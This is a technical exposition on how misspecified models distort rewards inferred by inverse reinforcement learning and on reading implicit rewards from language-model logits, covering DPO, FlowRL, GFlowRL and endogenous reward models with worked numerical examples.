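An observer who wrongly assumes that a person has accurate beliefs about the dynamics is using a misspecified model, one that doesn't match how the person chooses. All the standard models are misspecified to some extent, since human behaviour differs detectably from the behaviour they generate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. It assumes unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model.

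Of the three models compared, optimal choice tolerates no misspecification. Softmax over hard values tolerates much more, and the causal entropy model, which uses soft values, falls in between.

Softmax over hard values does well if the aim is only to find the best policy, because an observer who uses it treats the most common action in each state as the best one. The inferred reward therefore leads to the right policy whenever the person takes the best action in each state more often than any other, whatever the exact probabilities are.

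The soft model is more sensitive because it includes the value of later choices. Suppose that stopping in state A of the two-state example gives 0.9 instead of 1, so continuing and then taking the high reward is the best plan. A person who follows the hard rule continues 52.5 per cent of the time. An observer who uses the soft model and knows all the other rewards values the choice in B at 1.313. To explain why the person doesn't continue more often, the observer infers a reward of −0.313 for continuing, which makes stopping look best.

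The hard rule can fail too. If stopping gives 1.1, stopping is best, but a chooser who follows the soft rule continues 55 per cent of the time, so an observer who uses the hard rule would wrongly conclude that continuing is best.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the errors as a distance between rewards. Their measure first removes any shaping, along with any changes that leave each action's average reward the same. It then scales both rewards to the same size and takes the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Subtracting one reward from the other without these steps doesn't work, because doubling a reward changes its values but not which policies are better, and a very small reward and its negative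 are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

By this measure, a wrong temperature does no harm because, apart from shaping, it only rescales the inferred rewards. But even a slight error in the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to a very large error in the reward.

The reason lies in the ambiguity described in the previous section, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the two problems together. Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only for the right discount factor. Suppose that an observer of the original two-state example assumes γ = 0.9 when it is really 1. For any number c, the following rewards fit the choices perfectly:

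| Stop | Continue | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.862 | −0.549 − 0.9c | −0.313 + c | −1.313 + c |

At the true discount factor, continuing and then taking the high reward has a total of −0.862 + 0.1c, while stopping has a total of −0.862. The two should be equal, but continuing looks better by 10 at c = 100 and worse by 10 at c = −100. The observer can't rule out either value of c from the data.

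Assuming the wrong dynamics causes the same problem when the reward depends on the outcome. An observer who thinks the gambler's coin is fair can fit the choices with any rewards for winning and losing that average 1.405, such as 102.81 for winning and −100 for losing, or −97.19 and 100. If the chance of winning is really 0.7, the gamble is worth about 42 under the first pair and about −38 under the second.

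These are worst cases, in which the observer is free to pick an extreme reward. Knowing some of the rewards can limit the error. If the observer who assumes γ = 0.9 also knows that continuing and taking the low reward both give 0, the inferred reward for stopping is 0.869 instead of 1. That error still makes continuing look slightly better than stopping, but it is small and bounded. Skalse and Abate allow for this kind of prior knowledge by defining tolerance relative to whatever set of rewards the observer considers possible.

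## Rewards implied by language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax of the logits gives the probability that each token comes next. These probabilities are the model's policy. Anyone with access to the logits can compute them exactly, whereas a person's policy has to be estimated from their choices. It is harder to decide what reward, if any, the probabilities reveal.

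### Rewards relative to a reference policy

Developers first train a model to predict text. They then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, with a reward r(x,y) for giving response y to prompt x. Maximising the reward alone can lead to strange text that happens to score well, so they also penalise divergence from a reference policy π₀, normally the model as it was before this stage. For each prompt, the aim is to maximise

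expected r(x,y) − τ × (divergence of π from π₀)

Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, give the solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ)

This is the formula for a chooser who pays for information, except that the weights π₀ are now fixed in advance. The largest possible value of the objective is again τ log Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

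r(x,y) = τ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + τ log Z(x)

Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards 1 and 0, that the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and that τ = 1. The numbers are then the same as for the chooser who investigated two buttons: log Z is 0.620, and training raises the probability of the better answer to 0.731. An observer who knows both policies and log Z can recover the rewards:

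log(0.731/0.5) + 0.620 = 0.380 + 0.620 = 1

log(0.269/0.5) + 0.620 = −0.620 + 0.620 = 0

Inferring the difference in reward between two answers requires the reference policy π₀ as well as the trained policy. If π₀ had given the better answer a probability of 0.1, training would have raised it to 0.232. An observer who ignored π₀ would then infer that the worse answer's reward was higher by 1.197.

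### Why log Z cancels between two answers

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ responses of just 20 tokens, so nobody can compute it directly. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

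1/(1 + exp(−(r(x,A) − r(x,B))))

This is a softmax choice between two rewards. Both rewards contain the same term, τ log Z(x), because it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

r(x,A) − r(x,B) = τ log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − τ log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x))

Putting the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each human judgement in terms of π and π₀. Training adjusts π to make the recorded judgements as likely as possible, without a separate reward model or partition function. In the example, people prefer the better answer 73.1 per cent of the time. At τ = 1 the trained model also gives that answer 73.1 per cent of the time, but at τ = 0.5 a model trained on the same judgements gives it 88.1 per cent of the time.

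The cost is that the log-ratios, often called implicit rewards, can't be compared across prompts. Suppose that every right answer has a reward of 1 and every wrong one a reward of 0. If the reference policy is right with probability p, then at τ = 1 the partition function is 1 − p + pe. The log-ratios depend on how hard the prompt is:

| How often the reference policy is right | log Z | Log-ratio of a right answer | Log-ratio of a wrong answer |
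|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.017 | 0.983 | −0.017 |
| 50% | 0.620 | 0.380 | −0.620 |
| 90% | 0.935 | 0.065 | −0.935 |

A right answer to the easy prompt scores barely higher than a wrong answer to the hard one. This doesn't matter when comparing answers to the same prompt. But someone who used the scores to find a model's worst answers across many prompts would mostly find mistakes on easy questions.

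Even for a single prompt, implicit rewards have a practical weakness. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that they tend to generalise worse, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data, than explicit reward models, which add a small scoring layer to the language model. This is surprising because both can use the same data, loss function and language model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises implicit rewards for mixing the quality of a response with the model's own probability of writing it, which may be poor.

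### Estimating log Z during training

Some training methods do need log Z. Standard ones such as PPO and GRPO push a model towards high rewards, and it may end up solving every problem in the same way. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, instead try to match the whole distribution π₀ exp(r/τ)/Z, so that different good solutions all keep some probability. For each sampled response they minimise

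(log Z(x) + log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) − r(x,y)/τ)²

which is zero when the reward identity holds. A small network, trained alongside the language model, supplies log Z(x). On six mathematics benchmarks, FlowRL raised the average accuracy of a model with 32 billion parameters to 48.4 per cent, against 43.3 for PPO and 38.3 for GRPO.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, tested whether the learned log Z contributed to such gains by replacing it with random numbers of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Average accuracy in a model with 7 billion parameters didn't fall:

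| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.02% |
| GRPO | 32.48% |
| FlowRL, learned log Z | 35.63% |
| FlowRL, random numbers for log Z | 36.19% |
| GFlowRL without clipping | 37.02% |
| GFlowRL | 40.92% |

The random version did better on three benchmarks and worse on three. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network had too little time to learn, because it starts untrained and this kind of training often lasts only a few hundred steps.

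A further reason may lie in the gradient of the loss, which for one response is twice the quantity in brackets times the gradient of log π(y|x). An error of c in log Z therefore adds 2c times the gradient of log π. This term averages to zero over responses drawn from π, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one, so the error makes training noisier without pushing the policy in any particular direction. This is only approximately true in FlowRL, which adjusts for response length and reused samples. FlowRL also rescales the rewards for each prompt to average zero, so at the start, when π equals π₀, the best-fitting log Z is zero for every prompt and the network has nothing to learn about how prompts differ.

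The noise can still be harmful. In the FlowRL training log that Liu and colleagues examined, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. Their method, GFlowRL, drops the network and averages

r(x,y)/τ + log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x)

over the responses already sampled for the prompt. *f*-Trajectory Balance* (2026) uses the same estimate.

This average is the variational bound described earlier, so it tends to underestimate log Z. In the example with two answers, the average is 0.5 before training, while log Z is 0.620. After training, both answers give 0.620. The initial gap of 0.120 is the divergence between an accuracy of 0.5 and the target accuracy of 0.731. This is an instance of a result that Tan and Hong prove for rewards based on correctness. The bias matters little here because a constant error doesn't push the policy toward any answer.

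Much of GFlowRL's advantage may come from clipping the discrepancy for extreme responses rather than from dropping the network, since without clipping its accuracy was only 1.4 points above FlowRL's. The strongest evidence for dropping the network comes from two larger models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, on which FlowRL failed to converge. GFlowRL reached 78.3 and 83.4 per cent on these models, compared with 75.8 and 82.4 for GRPO.

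### Logits as soft action values

One can also treat each token as a separate decision. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics are deterministic because the token is simply added to the text. With γ = 1 and τ = 1, the logits take the place of the soft action values Q(s,a), and their log-sum-exp takes the place of V(s). The reward for a token is then

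r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′)

where s′ is the text with the new token added. For the token that ends the response, the reward is just the logit.

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) use this equation to connect two kinds of model. A next-token model normalises its probabilities at every step, while an energy-based model scores each complete response and normalises once over all responses. They prove that every set of token rewards corresponds to exactly one set of logits, and that under this correspondence the two models give every response the same probability. The log partition function over whole responses equals the soft value of the prompt, which is the earlier result for trajectory sums with deterministic transitions and undiscounted rewards. The partition function is always finite here because responses have a maximum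 length.

Computing rewards from logits takes only one log-sum-exp per token, but computing logits from rewards requires summing over all possible continuations. Blondel and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict only the next token doesn't in principle prevent it from planning ahead, because each token's logit has to include the soft value of everything that could follow. On artificial languages small enough to compute the sums exactly, both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss, with nearly identical learning curves.

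The proof assumes a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly. A real model must estimate the value of all possible futures from the text so far, and may do it badly. Blondel and colleagues bound the divergence between the two models by twice the maximum length times the largest error in any logit. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 20, so the two distributions could still be very different.

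Adding the same constant to every logit in one context leaves the token probabilities unchanged but raises V there, which shapes the implied rewards in the way described earlier. Ordinary next-token training doesn't determine these constants, because its loss depends only on the probabilities. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses this freedom to define an energy function and trains that function to make the output more coherent.

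### Rewards from pretrained models

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose using these token rewards to judge and train language models. They show that the logits of a model trained on next-token prediction maximise the inverse soft-Q learning objective with the penalty removed. They call the reward computed from those logits "endogenous" because it needs no human preference data beyond what went into the model.

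When one adds up the token rewards over a response, the intermediate soft values cancel and leave

log π(y|x) + V(x)

V(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the soft values don't affect how the endogenous reward ranks two answers to the same prompt. The answer the model is more likely to write gets the higher reward.

Li and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. They took the logits from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions:

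| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average over difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| Best trained reward model tested | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% |
| Asking the same model whether the answer is correct | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 64.6% |

Matching a trained reward model without further training is impressive, but the endogenous reward beat that model only on chat, and its accuracy on code was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

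Li and colleagues also prove that the endogenous reward will predict preferences well if the model's probabilities are close to those of an expert who follows the softmax rule for the true reward. Their bound on the prediction error is half the response length times the largest error in any log probability. For a response of 1,000 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 5, but the prediction error cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore uninformative for long responses unless the model matches the expert almost perfectly.

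Li and colleagues then used the endogenous reward of a mathematics model to train the same model further, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The softmax policy for a model's own endogenous reward at τ = 1 is the model itself, so the gain has to come from making the model less random. The experiment used a divergence penalty of only 0.01. If the reference was the starting model, π₀, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀ raised to the power 101, which puts nearly all the probability on the most likely response. In their example, the original model drifts into nonsense and computer code, while the retrained one gives a short, clear solution. They compare the retrained model only with the original, both sampled at a temperature of 0.6. Sampling the original at a lower temperature would have shown whether the extra training was necessary.

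Likelihood can also be a misleading measure of quality. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, spread evenly over ten wordings, and one particular wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, always in the same words. As in the red bus and blue bus problem, the wrong answer is more likely than any single wording of the right one, so a policy that maximises the endogenous reward always gives the wrong answer. The reward also depends on length. A response of 200 tokens with an average log probability of −0.22 per token has a total of −44, while one of 100 tokens at −0.36 has a total of −36, so the shorter response scores higher although its tokens were less probable on average. Li and colleagues warn that training on the endogenous reward could amplify a model's existing biases.

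### When the implied reward is more than notation

*Direct Value Optimization* (2025) credits Rafailov and colleagues with the 2024 result that any language model is an optimal soft Q-function under some reward. This also holds for a table of how often each word follows another, because any policy is consistent with many rewards. Calling a model's logits "action values" is therefore not evidence that the model values or plans anything.

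The main obstacle is that any set of probabilities is consistent with the softmax model. Reading rewards from a language model's probabilities is therefore informative only if other evidence could contradict that reading. The shaping ambiguity is a smaller problem, because it doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

A model trained by reinforcement learning provides such a check, because it was trained on an actual reward. If training reached the optimum, τ log(π/π₀) should match that reward up to a constant for each prompt, which anyone with the reward can test. *ShiQ* (2025) trains the logits to satisfy the Bellman equation for a given reward. The constants in the logits are then meaningful, because changing them would violate the equation.

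For a model trained only to predict text, the reward would have to be that of the people who wrote the text. The survey on reward modelling lists two assumptions behind the endogenous reward, that steps are deterministic and that the training data come from nearly optimal experts. The first is true by construction, but the second is doubtful for text from the internet, where a common mistake can easily appear more often than its correction. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof about logits and concludes that pretraining builds a reward for the logical consistency of the data. That doesn't follow, because the proof would apply equally to a model trained on illogical text.

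RM-Bench is a suitable outside check because its judgements don't come from the model's logits. The results support the claim that likelier responses are often better, which can be stated without mentioning soft values. Another test by Li and colleagues shows that any reward the model has depends heavily on the prompt, and that a few sentences of instructions can reverse many of its preferences. The endogenous reward picked the preferred response in 77 per cent of academic comparisons when the instruction was written for academic preferences, but in only 30 per cent when it was written for entertainment.

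Researchers have also looked for values inside the network. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the soft value equations as motivation, not proof, for the idea that some neurons might predict value. Value here means the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from the current point. This probability doesn't depend on the constants in the logits, and researchers can measure it by letting the model finish many times, so they can test whether the neurons predict it.

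He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, used the log-sum-exp itself to help weight tokens in training. They trained models to act in games and other tasks, where most of the output is reasoning and only a few tokens are actions. Their "energy" for a token is −V(s), computed from a fixed copy of the model. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the average energy of the action tokens correlated at 0.54 with how much the reward varied between attempts at the same puzzle. For reasoning tokens the correlation was about zero. They then gave less weight to reasoning tokens and more to action tokens with high energy. With PPO, a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate on Sokoban rose from 26.2 to 37.5 per cent, though these figures don't separate the effect of the energy from that of the lower weight on reasoning.

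The correlation is with the spread of rewards, not their level, which suggests that V tracks the model's uncertainty more than how well things are going. It also may not hold for other models, because the energies depend on the undetermined constants in the logits.
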